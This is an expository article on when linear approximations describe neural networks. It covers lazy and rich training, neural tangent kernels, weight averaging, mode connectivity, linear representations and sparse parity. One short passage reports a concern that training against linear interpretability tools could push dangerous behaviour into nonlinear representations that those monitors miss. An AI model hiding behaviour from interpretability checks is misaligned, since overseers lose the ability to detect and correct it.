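# When linear approximations mislead about neural networks and learned agents

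## What it means to linearize a learned system

Linearizing a function means replacing it, near a chosen point, with its value at that point plus its first derivative there times the displacement from the point. Engineers linearize machines to control them, and physicists linearize a pendulum that swings only a little. Researchers linearize neural networks because a trained network is hard to reason about as a whole, while linear functions are well understood. When the approximation holds, researchers can use it to predict how training will proceed, identify what a network represents or determine whether a controller will stay stable. The linear formula still gives a definite answer when the approximation fails, because it doesn't indicate how far from the chosen point it is reliable.

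### Networks, weights and derivatives

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, gives the example of telling cats from dogs. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels amounts to 30,000 numbers, and the network has to map these to 0 for a dog or 1 for a cat. Conceptually, Hanada notes, the task is the same as fitting a straight line or a cubic curve to points on a graph. What differs is the function doing the fitting. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, work mainly with the two-layer network, which up to a scaling factor is

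f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + a₂σ(w₂·x) + … + a_Nσ(w_N·x).

Each of the N hidden units multiplies the inputs x by its own weights w, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function σ, the activation function. The output is a weighted sum of the results. A common choice of σ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. A layer's activations are the vector of numbers its units produce for one input.

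Training starts with a loss function, which measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. Gradient descent computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight, moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. The learning rate controls the size of each step. Every step relies on a linearization, because the derivative describes the slope only at the current weights.

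In one variable, the linearization is the tangent line: f(x) ≈ f(x₀) + f′(x₀)(x − x₀). With several variables, the linearization sums each variable's derivative times its displacement, and if there are also several outputs, the derivatives form a matrix called the Jacobian. The remainder is the difference between the true function and its linearization, and for a smooth function it is roughly half the second derivative times the square of the displacement. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) applies this first-order formula to language models. The formula can be applied to any variable. For instance, *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models* (2026) expands a network jointly in its inputs and weights, which requires a Jacobian for each.

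### Four things that may be linear

The output may be linear as a function of the weights. The cubic c₀ + c₁x + c₂x² + c₃x³ is linear in its coefficients because they only multiply fixed functions of x, even though its graph against x is curved. A linearized network has the same form. Misiakiewicz and Montanari write it out for two layers with activation function σ, and the changes in the weights appear only as multipliers of σ(w·x) and of x times σ′(w·x), with w frozen at its starting value. The input still passes through σ and its derivative. A model can therefore be exactly linear in its weights and strongly nonlinear in its input, so a network's nonlinear activation functions do not refute the claim that it trains like a linear model.

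A model can also be linear in its input x but nonlinear in its weights. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, study networks of this kind, which have no activation functions but multiply weights together, as in a sum of terms xᵢaᵢbᵢ. Such a network is called "linear", while a "linearized" network is one that follows its first-order expansion in the weights. The three-layer linear network that Karkada (2024) analyses in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* can train in a linearized way or not, depending on how one scales its initial weights and gradients.

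A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as whether a sentence is in French. The linear representation hypothesis is that some features (in its weak form) or all features (in its strong form) correspond to directions in activation space. It concerns the geometry within a layer and involves no derivative with respect to the weights.

The readout from activations to a label may be linear. For example, a researcher records activations for many sentences, some of them French, and trains a linear classifier, known as a linear probe, to separate the French sentences from the rest. The researcher chose to make the probe linear, so the open question is what its success implies about the network. A probe also differs from a tangent because it is fitted to data. The tangent to x³ at zero is flat, while the least-squares line through x³ between −1 and 1 has a slope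 of 0.6. Both are linear approximations, but only the fitted line shows that x³ changes with x.

A system that acts has dynamics, the rule by which its state changes, and a policy, the rule by which it picks an action. Either may be linear. For example, a controller has a linear policy if it pushes a cart back towards the middle of its track with a force proportional to the cart's distance from the middle. When the dynamics are linear and the objective is quadratic, the optimal controller is the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), which also has a linear policy.

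Evidence for one of these claims does not necessarily support the others. In the two-layer network above, for example, the output is a weighted sum of the hidden activations, so it is exactly linear in them even if the weights followed a highly nonlinear path during training.

### A model with two weights

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon (2026) lists solvable idealized settings as one of five bodies of work that point towards a theory of deep learning. The smallest useful setting is a network with one input, fixed at 1, and one hidden unit with no activation function. If the incoming weight is a and the outgoing weight is b, the output is f = ab.

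Suppose the output ab must rise by 3, and we use the linearization to choose one step δ for both weights a and b. The derivative of ab is b with respect to a and a with respect to b. If both weights start at the same value a, the linearization predicts a rise of 2aδ, so we choose δ = 3/(2a). The true rise is (a + δ)² − a² = 2aδ + δ² = 3 + δ², so the linearization omits a remainder of δ².

Starting from a = b = 1, each weight moves 1.5 and the output rises by 5.25, which is 75% more than the intended 3. Starting from a = b = 10, each weight moves 0.15 and the output rises by 3.02.

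| Start (a = b) | Step in each weight | Output before and after | True rise (3 wanted) | a² + b² before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 → 6.25 | 5.25 | 2 → 12.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 9 → 12.25 | 3.25 | 18 → 24.5 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 100 → 103.02 | 3.02 | 200 → 206.05 |

The last column is the model's neural tangent kernel (NTK). The kernel is the inner product of a network's weight gradients at two inputs, and it measures how a training step on one input changes the output on the other. With a single input it reduces to the sum of the squared derivatives, here a² + b², which can be checked from the matrix formula in *From Lazy to Rich* (2024). Gradient descent moves a in proportion to b and b in proportion to a, so to first order the output changes in proportion to a² + b². In one step, the kernel grows 6.25-fold from the small start and by about 3% from the large start. *On the Surprising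 Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) derives exact one-step formulas for the output and the kernel of a two-layer linear network of any width. With the width and the input set to 1, they give the same output of 6.25 and kernel of 12.5.

When the kernel barely changes throughout training, the network behaves like a model linear in its weights, and researchers call this the lazy regime. When the kernel and the internal representations change substantially, they call it feature learning or the rich regime. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) gives a criterion that can be computed before training starts. The criterion is the distance between output and target times the size of the second derivative, divided by the squared size of the first derivative. A value far below 1 guarantees lazy training under the square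 loss, though training may be lazy even when the value is large. For f = ab the second derivative has size 1, so the criterion is 3/(a² + b²), which is 1.5 for the small start and 0.015 for the large one. In this model, the relative error of the step happens to be half the criterion in every row of the table.

The accuracy of a linearization depends on the size of the required change in output relative to the slope and the curvature, so large weights alone don't make a model linear. In the product-of-weights model of *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (2020), the starting kernel grows with the square of the initial weight size, as it does between the first and last rows here. But the target also rises between those rows, from 4 to 103. If the target stays at 4, the output of a model starting from a = b = 10 has to fall by 96. The linearization then gives a step of −4.8 in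 each weight, which brings the output to 27.04 instead of 4. The criterion is 0.48, which is far from negligible.

### The remainder under smaller steps

Halving the step from 1.5 to 0.75 cuts the remainder in the example from 2.25 to 0.5625, a factor of four. For smooth functions in general, halving a small step also cuts the remainder by about a factor of four, because the remainder scales with the square of the step. Where the second derivative is zero, the remainder shrinks faster. Misiakiewicz and Montanari show that the remainder for networks is at most the squared distance the weights have moved, times a constant that measures how quickly the Jacobian changes.

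Programmers check derivatives by measuring how fast the linear approximation's error shrinks as the step gets smaller. In a sample run in dolfin-adjoint's *Verification*, a documentation page for software that differentiates physical simulations, the step is halved three times and the error falls by a factor of about four each time, from about 8.8 ten-millionths to 2.2, 0.55 and 0.14. If the gradient had been wrong, the error would only have halved each time.

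Passing the test means that the derivative is right and the function is smooth nearby, but the linearization may still be inaccurate at the step one wants to take. The product ab passes perfectly at a step of 1.5, even though the prediction there is badly off. Other functions give even less warning. The hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped activation function that levels off at 1, has slope 1 at zero, and small steps from there do not reveal the plateau. Its linearization at zero errs by about 0.0003 at a displacement of 0.1, but at a displacement of 5 it predicts 5, while the true value is just under 1.

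In a ReLU network, halving the step may not shrink the remainder fourfold, because ReLU has a kink at zero, where it has no derivative. Suppose a single unit has an input of 1, and therefore a slope of 1. Lowering the input by 4, 2 and 1 leaves remainders of 3, 1 and 0, and any smaller step also leaves a remainder of 0 because the unit is linear over that range. If the input is exactly 0, halving the step only halves the remainder on at least one side of the kink, whatever slope the software assigns. The remainder also only halves in a dolfin-adjoint example with a non-differentiable operation.

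*Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (Itin, 2026) shows that, averaged over many inputs, the kinks contribute a remainder of δ²/2 times the density of unit inputs at the threshold, where δ is the change in a unit's input. The fourfold pattern therefore returns, but only on average. With a fixed, finite set of examples, a small enough step carries no unit across its threshold, and this contribution disappears. A researcher who measures at tiny steps and extrapolates to realistic ones will therefore miss it.

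Automatic differentiation, the standard way software computes derivatives, returns zero for the second derivative of a ReLU and omits the spike at the kink, so computing second derivatives does not help. *On the failure of ReLU activation for physics-informed machine learning* (2025) identifies this omission as a likely reason ReLU networks fail at certain physics problems. Squaring the ReLU removes the jump in slope, and networks with this change performed as well as those with a smooth activation function. Training may also leave the weights at or near a kink. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) gives a one-unit network whose best weights lie exactly on a kink, so a researcher has to check the trained network itself.

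### Three ways a linear approximation misleads

A linear approximation can fail because the step is too large, as in the first row of the table. This happens in language models too. *Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024) shifted the activations of individual neurons and measured how the model's output probabilities changed. The relation was close to linear for small shifts and became less so as the range of shifts grew or as more neurons were involved. Larger models looked more linear, which the paper attributes to the smaller influence of each neuron. One can either shorten the step or measure the remainder at the step size in use. A falling loss doesn't show that the approximation is accurate, because gradient descent can often reduce the loss when the linearization has the direction right but the amount wrong. In the first row, half the squared error drops from 4.5 to about 2.5 even though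 the output overshoots its target by 2.25.

The linearization point can also move. Suppose the model starts from a = b = 1 and takes ten short steps, each aimed at a rise of 0.3, with the derivatives recomputed before every step. The total rise is 3.11, close to the intended 3. If all ten steps use the starting derivatives instead, each weight moves 0.15 per step and the total rise is 5.25 again. Each step is still short, but the derivatives are out of date. Once a and b have reached 2.5, the original derivatives understate the effect of a small further step by a factor of about 2.5, however small the step is.

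Chizat and colleagues make the same distinction for training as a whole. The true and linearized paths always agree at the start, and lazy training is the less expected case in which they still agree at the end. Nam and colleagues show how much the two paths can differ in models built from products of weights. Each weight sets how fast the other learns, so two small weights learn slowly at first and then faster as they grow. If the product starts at 0.01, the target is 1 and the input has unit variance, then by their formula the product reaches half the target at time 2.3. A model that is linear in its weights and starts from zero reaches half the target at time 0.69, with no initial delay.

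A linear fit can also be accurate but describe something the system does not use, an error unrelated to distance. The simulations in *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) include networks with added neurons that have random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. These neurons respond to the input but cannot affect the output. If one happened to track whether a sentence is in French, a linear probe could identify French perfectly from the activations, even though the network would not use that information. The same simulations multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by a constant and divide its outgoing weights by the same constant, which enlarges the activations without changing the output, so the size of a signal does not indicate its influence either. Taking shorter steps or recomputing derivatives does not correct the probe, because its fit relates activations to labels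 and never involves the network's output. The derivative of the output with respect to the idle neuron is zero, which does reflect the neuron's lack of influence.

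## The view that networks are nearly linear where it matters

A network can be strongly nonlinear as a whole and still be close to linear in the parts that researchers want to read or change. The machine-learning researcher Beren Millidge argued that this is true of trained networks in the April 2023 essay *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*. Millidge called the idea speculative but saw a surprising amount of circumstantial evidence for it. If the idea is right, researchers could find the direction that represents a concept and then measure, amplify or remove the concept with simple vector arithmetic. Millidge hoped this might lead to internal lie detectors, and thought alignment researchers were making their problem harder than necessary by treating networks as inscrutable.

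### A linear space inside a nonlinear network

Readers of the essay asked what was supposed to be linear, and one proposed testing whether multiplying an input by k also multiplies the network's output by k. Millidge replied that the map from input to output is clearly nonlinear and that the claim concerns the features in between. In this picture, one nonlinear function encodes the input as an internal vector, and another decodes that vector into the output. Researchers can add and scale these internal vectors. Adding a "sunglasses" vector to the vector for a face and decoding the sum should therefore give the same face wearing sunglasses, whereas adding the pixels of two photographs usually gives a double exposure. Millidge guessed that feature representations are about 90% linear, but he called this guess completely uncalibrated.

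*Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear* cites evidence from activations and weights. People had long been able to move smoothly along directions for long hair or sunglasses in image generators. Linear probes recover a good deal of information from activations, and erasing a linear subspace often removes a concept. The logit lens, which applies a language model's output layer to its intermediate activations, also works. Users of the image generator Stable Diffusion merge models by taking weighted sums of their weights. Researchers can often add up the weight changes from separate rounds of further training, and averaging the weights of several snapshots from one training run can produce a model that outperforms each of them.

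The claims about weights are easier to test than those about activations, because one can run the averaged model and measure its accuracy.

### Averaging the weights of separate models

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further, usually on a narrower task. Averaging two fine-tuned models means building a single network in which each weight is the mean of the corresponding weights in the two models. If the output were exactly linear in the weights, this network would give the average of the two models' outputs.

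The two-weight model f = ab shows how averaging weights can succeed or fail. Suppose the target output is 4. The pairs (2, 2) and (1.9, 2.105) both give 4 to within 0.003, and so does their average. The pairs (1, 4) and (4, 1) also give 4, but their average, (2.5, 2.5), gives 6.25.

In *Model soups* (2022), Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues tested weight averaging on CLIP, a model pretrained on images paired with text. They fine-tuned 72 copies on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, varying the learning rate, data augmentation and other settings between copies. Their "uniform soup" averages the weights of all the copies. Their "greedy soup" starts with the best copy and adds each further one only if the average does no worse on held-out images. For comparison, they also built an ensemble, which runs every copy and averages the outputs, and so takes many times the computation.

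| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Mean accuracy on five altered test sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single copy | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Uniform soup | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Ensemble | 81.19 | 50.77 |

The uniform soup and the ensemble would agree exactly if the networks' raw outputs were linear in the weights, because the ensemble averages those outputs before they are converted into probabilities. The two differ by 1.2 points on ImageNet and by 0.7 points in the other direction on the altered test sets, so the linear approximation is good, though not exact, over the distances that fine-tuning covers. It got worse at high learning rates, where Wortsman and colleagues found that ensembles beat soups. This is consistent with an approximation error that grows as the copies move apart.

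### Straight lines between solutions

Averaging two models tests only the midpoint between them. Two solutions have linear mode connectivity if the loss, or the error rate, stays low along the whole straight line between their weights. The barrier is the largest rise along that line. In the two-weight model, half the squared error is zero at (1, 4) and (4, 1) but rises to about 2.5 at the midpoint between them, so the barrier is about 2.5.

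Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measured the barrier between pairs of image classifiers, meaning the rise in error along the straight line between their weights. They made two copies of a network with identical random weights, trained each on the same data in a different random order, and evaluated 30 networks along the line between the results. In all but the smallest network, the error in the middle rose to the level of random guessing. They then repeated the experiment, but trained the network for some time before copying it. ResNet-20, a small image classifier, needed 2,000 steps before copying, or 3% of its training, for the barrier to fall below their threshold of two percentage points. The larger ResNet-50 needed about 20%. The lower barrier was not explained by the copies spending less time training separately,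 because two of the smaller networks gave indistinguishable results when their copies trained for the full length after the split.

Sharing an initialization is therefore not enough if the initialization is random. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, found the same contrast in fine-tuning. There was no barrier between two classifiers fine-tuned from one pretrained model, but there was one between two classifiers trained from the same random weights. On a set of clip-art images, the fine-tuned pair were 178 units apart in weight space, and the randomly initialized pair were 822 units apart.

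Networks can be very sensitive to small changes early in training. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed all randomness from training, so that two identical copies of a network would stay identical, and then perturbed one of them. Changing a single weight early in training reliably produced a loss barrier between the trained copies, but the same change later did not. Pretrained networks tolerated perturbations orders of magnitude larger. However, more pretraining sometimes made language models less stable, so a well-trained starting point does not guarantee that fine-tuned copies will average well.

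Symmetries in the weights are another source of barriers between independently trained networks, as Millidge noted when a commenter objected that many solutions are not connected. Reordering a layer's hidden units, along with the weights into and out of them, does not change the network's function. Two networks may therefore compute much the same thing with their units in different orders, and averaging their weights mixes unrelated units. The pairs (1, 4) and (4, 1) differ by a similar symmetry, the rescaling of incoming against outgoing weights. Millidge expected solutions to be connected once researchers accounted for such symmetries.

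*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) largely supported this. Li and Shen transformed independently trained models in ways that leave each model's function unchanged, including reordering parts and rotating internal coordinates. The loss barrier between the models nearly vanished for language models with 160 million parameters, and small barriers remained for models with billions. But the method uses gradient descent to choose transformations that lower the loss along the line between the models. The result therefore shows that the loss can stay nearly constant along a straight line between suitably transformed versions of the two models, which is weaker than showing that the original weights combine linearly.

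Within a single training run, averaging has become ordinary practice. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed team, averaged checkpoints of language models during pretraining. Scores on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 31.1 to 36.6 for a model with 13 billion parameters and from 54.3 to 61.6 for one with 100 billion. Early in training, averages over widely spaced checkpoints did worse than no averaging, probably because they included weights that were still changing fast. The base model described in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) is a weighted average of its last six checkpoints, taken about 1.6 billion tokens apart. (A token is a word or piece of a word.)

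These gains are weaker evidence for linearity than they look. At a constant learning rate, the weights keep jumping around a low point of the loss, and their average lies nearer the bottom. Averaging helps in this way only if the loss is roughly bowl-shaped over a short distance. A model linear in its weights has a bowl-shaped loss under the usual training objectives, but so do many nonlinear models close to a minimum.

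Interpolation is less consistently linear between models trained further on different kinds of data. *Diffract* (2026) took language models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, trained copies further on mathematics, general text, code or instructions, and interpolated between the copies. On mathematics, the interpolated models' quality fell below a straight line between the endpoints when the original pretraining had covered 20 billion tokens. It was approximately linear at 400 billion tokens and rose above the line at 4 trillion. At every amount of pretraining, a model trained on a mixture of the data did better than the interpolated models.

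### Why training might produce linear structure

Millidge offered several reasons to expect linearity. Abstractions in the world may combine additively. Training may be biased toward simple solutions, and linear ones are simple and generalize well. Researchers have also kept the architectures that train easily, whose activation functions are close to linear. Millidge also suggested that wide networks move little from their starting weights, as in the lazy regime. A commenter pointed to evidence that the tangent kernels of realistic networks change throughout training, and Millidge agreed that this explanation was bad in its specifics.

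Another commenter suggested that linear codes tolerate interference. A network stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap slightly. Suppose turning a feature on adds 1 to a reading, and overlapping features have already added 0.5. A linear readout still rises by 1, from 0.5 to 1.5. A readout that squares the value rises by 2, from 0.25 to 2.25, but would rise by only 1 without interference. The commenter had no proof that linear codes are the most robust, but the example shows why they might suit a network that combines many features at once.

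*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) derives linear structure from how language models learn to predict the next token. The model computes a vector f for the context and has a vector g for each possible next token. The softmax function makes each token's probability proportional to exp(f·g), so the log odds between two tokens are f·(g₁ − g₂).

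Suppose that in every context that leaves gender open, the odds of "king" against "queen" equal the odds of "man" against "woman". Then g(king) − g(queen) and g(man) − g(woman) have the same inner product with the vector f of every such context, so their projections onto the space spanned by these vectors are equal. A single direction in that space then represents gender, at least for these pairs.

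The odds rarely match exactly, so Jiang and colleagues added an argument about gradient descent. When a context settles the gender, the wrong word should have a probability near zero. The softmax can approach zero only if f·(g₁ − g₂) becomes very large in magnitude, so training keeps lengthening the difference vectors to separate "male" contexts from "female" ones. With the context vectors held fixed, this is a classification problem in which gradient descent converges to the single direction that best separates the two groups. The difference vectors for all the word pairs therefore become parallel.

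Jiang and colleagues proved this for a simplified part of the training problem, with yes-or-no concepts and a distinct token for every combination of them. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between difference vectors was at least 0.97, where 1 means parallel. In the language model LLaMA-2, the average difference between French and Spanish versions of the same sentences was more closely aligned with the French–Spanish difference between tokens than with unrelated concepts, but the cosines were lower than in the simulations.

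The derivation also covers only the last layer, because the softmax formula applies only there, as Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. Steering for sentiment tends to work best in the middle layers, where the theorem does not apply.

Training data may explain why some relations look linear and others don't. Merullo, Smith and colleagues studied factual relations, such as country and capital, in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025). For each relation, they approximated the model's computation from the subject's activation to the answer's activation to first order, using the Jacobian averaged over eight examples. The averaged Jacobian understates the best slope, so they multiplied it by a constant fitted to each relation. They used the approximation to edit a subject's activation, for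 example to make the model answer that Miles Davis plays the guitar, and recorded how often such edits worked.

The success rate correlated strongly (r = 0.82) with how often a relation's subjects and objects appeared together in the training data. It exceeded 90% on average once they had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. The stage of training made no difference once a relation had passed the threshold. Merullo and colleagues did not alter the training data, so the result is a correlation, but it limits Millidge's claim, since linear approximations should work best for common facts and may fail for rare ones.

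### A separate matrix for every input

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) reports a result that sounds stronger than any of these. For a given text, Golden reproduced a language model's output vector by multiplying the input vectors by matrices, with a relative error of about one part in a million. The method worked on models as large as Llama 3.3 70B.

Golden obtains the matrices by freezing the nonlinear parts of the computation at the values they take for that text. For example, the activation function Swish multiplies x by sigmoid(x), an S-shaped function between 0 and 1. At x = 2, the sigmoid is 0.881 and the output is 1.762. Freezing the sigmoid at 0.881 turns Swish into multiplication by a constant, which gives exactly the same output at x = 2. Golden does the same for the normalization and attention steps, which turns the whole model into a chain of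 linear operations.

The frozen factor differs from the derivative, however. At x = 3, Swish with its factor frozen at x = 2 gives 2.642, while the true value is 2.858. Linearizing around x = 2 gives 2.852, an error about 40 times smaller. Freezing reproduces the output at x = 2 but is less accurate nearby, where a linearization is most useful.

Reproducing one output is also easy in principle, because for any nonzero input vector and any output vector, some matrix turns one into the other, however nonlinear the function between them. Golden's matrices are more interesting than an arbitrary choice because they come from the model's own operations. They have low rank, meaning that a few directions account for most of their effect, and some of these directions correspond to relevant words. For a prompt about the bridge out of Marin, a county north of San Francisco, these words included "bridge"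 and "highway". In a few pilot examples, a matrix computed for "The Golden Gate" also pushed the model towards that bridge on unrelated prompts, so at least some of what the matrix captures applies beyond its original prompt.

Golden says that the matrix holds only at the input used to compute it, and that it would be "extremely different" a short distance away. He considers this less serious for language models because real inputs are discrete tokens and never fill the space between them. Changing one word still produces a different input, which needs a new matrix. Researchers can therefore use the result to break down a computation they have already run, but not to predict the output for a neighbouring prompt. The result also does not bear directly on Millidge's claim, which requires the same direction to keep its meaning across many inputs.

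### What linear tools cannot find

Millidge's last explanation for the evidence was that people can perceive only linear features, and so find only linear features in networks. He called this the failure case, in which "we just miss all the massively nonlinear stuff". A commenter on *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear* added that machine-learning researchers know linear algebra better than any other mathematics, so they may see every problem as one for linear algebra.

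This worry applies less to the averaging experiments, since an averaged model either performs well or doesn't. It applies more to the evidence about features, because researchers usually look for features with linear methods. Lee and colleagues found that much of the literature assumes linear representations to justify its tools and does not test the assumption. Merullo and colleagues acknowledged that linear representations of common concepts might be more prevalent or merely easier to identify with current methods.

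They also found that the linear method largely misses one kind of fact that a model can recall. Given a few examples, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for a star 84% of the time, but edits based on the linear approximation worked only 44% of the time. On average, a star and its constellation had appeared together only about 21 times in the training data. How the model recalls these facts is still unknown.

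Millidge also thought that using linear tools could make the problem worse. If developers train a model against interpretability tools that detect only linear features, training might push dangerous behaviour into nonlinear representations, where those tools would not find it.

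## The view that the nonlinear part does the work

A linear approximation can fit well and still leave out the part of training that matters most. A model that is linear in its weights starts with a fixed set of functions of the input, and training changes only how much each one contributes to the output. Kernel theory calls these functions features, even if they don't represent anything a person would recognize. A deep network can change the functions themselves. It may start with random filters and end with units that respond to curves, wheels or cars. The view opposing Millidge's is that deep learning succeeds because it builds such features, and that a theory that holds them fixed cannot explain that success.

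### Why a kernel model cannot build features

*NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can’t Learn Features*, a 2021 post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues for this view using two idealizations of very wide networks. In the neural tangent kernel (NTK) limit, the width goes to infinity under a standard scaling of the weights, and the network trains exactly like its linearization. In the Gaussian-process (GP) model, one draws networks at random and keeps those that fit the training data. For infinitely wide networks, this also amounts to regression with a fixed kernel. In both cases, the hidden units compute the same functions after training as before.

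Suppose a layer has 10,000 hidden units with outgoing weights of about 1/100, and the output has to rise by 1. Each activation needs to shift by only 1/100 in the direction that raises the output, because 10,000 shifts of 1/100, each multiplied by a weight of 1/100, add up to 1. With a million units and weights of 1/1,000, shifts of 1/1,000 are enough. As the width grows, the change in each hidden unit shrinks towards zero while the output still moves by 1. Since each unit barely changes, a car detector would have to be among the random units from the start, which is very unlikely for so complex a function.

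The argument extends to transfer learning, in which a network fine-tuned on a new task benefits from what it learned on an old one. With a fixed kernel, the old task only changes where the new regression starts. If the old task left the model with a value v in a direction that the new data do not determine, fine-tuning keeps that value. If the correct value for the new task is −v, the squared error there is (2v)², four times what it would be if the model had started from zero. By contrast, a network that had learned to detect eyes could reverse the sign of the detector's outgoing weight.

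In the comments, the alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that a calculation about one step of gradient descent proves little about a full training run. The author replied that the result holds for any number of steps, and Wentworth accepted this. Wentworth also suggested that useful features might be combinations of units, in which many tiny changes can add up, as they do in the output. The author agreed that some combinations change at infinite width but thought that almost all do not. However many change, the tangent kernel, which governs all further learning, stays the same. The author also softened the claim that there is no transfer at all, saying instead that there is the minimum possible.

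Wentworth also wanted experiments. One study that seemed to show transfer with a tangent kernel turned out to have taken the kernel from a network already trained in the ordinary way. Another study compared networks of finite width with regression on kernels computed from the same networks before training. The networks did better by 0.5% on handwritten digits, 13% on CIFAR's small photographs and 18% on a subset of ImageNet. Making the networks wider narrowed the gap but did not close it. This moved Wentworth "moderately" towards the author's position.

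Another commenter pointed out that large random networks contain subnetworks that perform well without training, so car detectors might exist from the start. The author answered that pruning a network to find such a subnetwork means searching through exponentially many candidates. A kernel model does no such search, and a few units that happened to detect cars would hardly affect it among a vast number of others.

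The author acknowledged limits to this argument. It depends on how the weights and learning rates scale with width, and the researcher Greg Yang has derived a different infinite-width limit in which hidden units keep changing. Developers also tend to add depth along with width, which keeps real networks away from the kernel limit. Given enough data, a tangent-kernel model can also approximate any function on a fixed number of inputs. The author speculated in the thread that some simple functions would require far too much data, and this has been proved for certain functions.

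### Sparse parity

The standard example is sparse parity. Each input is a string of 100 random bits, written as +1 or −1, and the label is the product of three of them, say x₃x₁₇x₆₀. The learner is given inputs and labels, but not which of the 161,700 possible sets of three bits determines the label.

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) explains that these candidates are mutually orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two of them averages to zero over random inputs. For example, x₃x₁₇x₆₀ times x₃x₁₇x₆₁ equals x₆₀x₆₁, because the square of every bit is 1, and x₆₀x₆₁ is equally often +1 and −1. A learner who has guessed two of the three bits correctly therefore does no better than one who has guessed none, and can't tell that the guess is close.

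A kernel method predicts with a weighted sum a₁K(x, x₁) + … + aₙK(x, xₙ), where x₁ to xₙ are the training inputs and K is a fixed measure of similarity, such as the NTK. Training sets only the n coefficients. The learned function therefore lies in an n-dimensional function space that does not depend on the labels.

Such a space cannot come close to all the candidates at once. If three perpendicular arrows of length 1 start from the same point on a plane, the squared lengths of their shadows on the plane add up to 2, the plane's dimension, however the plane is tilted. Similarly, an n-dimensional space can capture on average at most n/M of the squared length of each of M orthogonal functions. The average squared error over all possible targets is therefore at least 1 − n/M, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. With 10,000 examples and 161,700 candidates, the average error is at least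 about 0.94.

*Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation* (2025) states the general result. To guarantee an expected squared error of ε on every parity of k bits out of d, a kernel method needs at least (1 − ε) times as many examples as there are such parities. The table applies this bound to d = 100. Its last column gives the number of random examples needed to leave, on average, fewer than 0.01 wrong parities that fit every label. With that many examples, a program that checks every candidate parity would almost certainly find the right one.

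| Relevant bits | Candidate parities | Examples a kernel needs to halve the error (at least) | Examples needed when checking every candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 14 |
| 2 | 4,950 | 2,475 | 19 |
| 3 | 161,700 | 80,850 | 24 |
| 4 | 3,921,225 | 1,960,613 | 29 |

The examples thus contain enough information long before a kernel method can use it. A kernel could favour one triple of bits, but only at the expense of the others. If K depends only on how many bits two inputs have in common, it gives all 161,700 triples equal weight. When K is scaled so that K(x, x) = 1, the weights of all parities add up to 1, so each triple has a weight of at most 1/161,700.

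*Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation* points out that choosing the inputs in advance does not help a kernel method either, although it makes the problem easy for other algorithms. Without noise in the labels, 100 inputs are enough. Each input has a different bit set to −1 and the rest set to 1, so its label is −1 exactly when that bit is relevant.

Adding features does not remove the limit. *The merged-staircase property* (2022) shows that the smaller of the number of examples and the number of features must be roughly as large as the number of orthogonal targets. The problem also extends beyond parity. According to *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023), linear methods need on the order of d^D examples to learn a degree-D function of a few unknown coordinates when the inputs have no preferred direction.

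### How gradient descent finds the relevant bits

A network can avoid this because its early gradients contain information about which bits matter. Barak and colleagues show this with a single ReLU unit whose weights all start at 1, so it is active whenever at least half the bits are +1. Their loss rewards agreement between the output and the label y, so the gradient for weight i has the same magnitude as the average of y·xᵢ over all inputs, where inputs that leave the unit inactive count as zero.

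With 101 bits and the label y = x₁x₂, the product y·x₁ for the relevant bit x₁ is x₂. When the unit is active, most bits are +1, so x₂ is slightly more likely to be +1, and the average is about 0.04. For an irrelevant bit such as x₃, y·x₃ is x₁x₂x₃, which has almost no relation to whether most bits are +1, so its average is only 0.0004 in size. The gradient is therefore 99 times as large on the two relevant weights as on the other 99.

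A gradient step makes the unit more sensitive to the relevant bits, and later steps can build on that. The linearized model has the same gradient at the start, but updating its weights never changes which inputs activate the unit.

The proof requires an even number of relevant bits. For a parity of three bits, the calculation would use the correlation between this unit's activity and products of two or four bits, and that correlation is zero. The proof also requires special starting weights and large batches of data. In less restrictive experiments, Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on 10 to 30 bits, of which two to four were relevant. The networks solved the task from ordinary random starting weights, including some with a single hidden unit. A fixed kernel with only as many features as these small networks have parameters could not fit all the parities unless its coefficients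 were very large.

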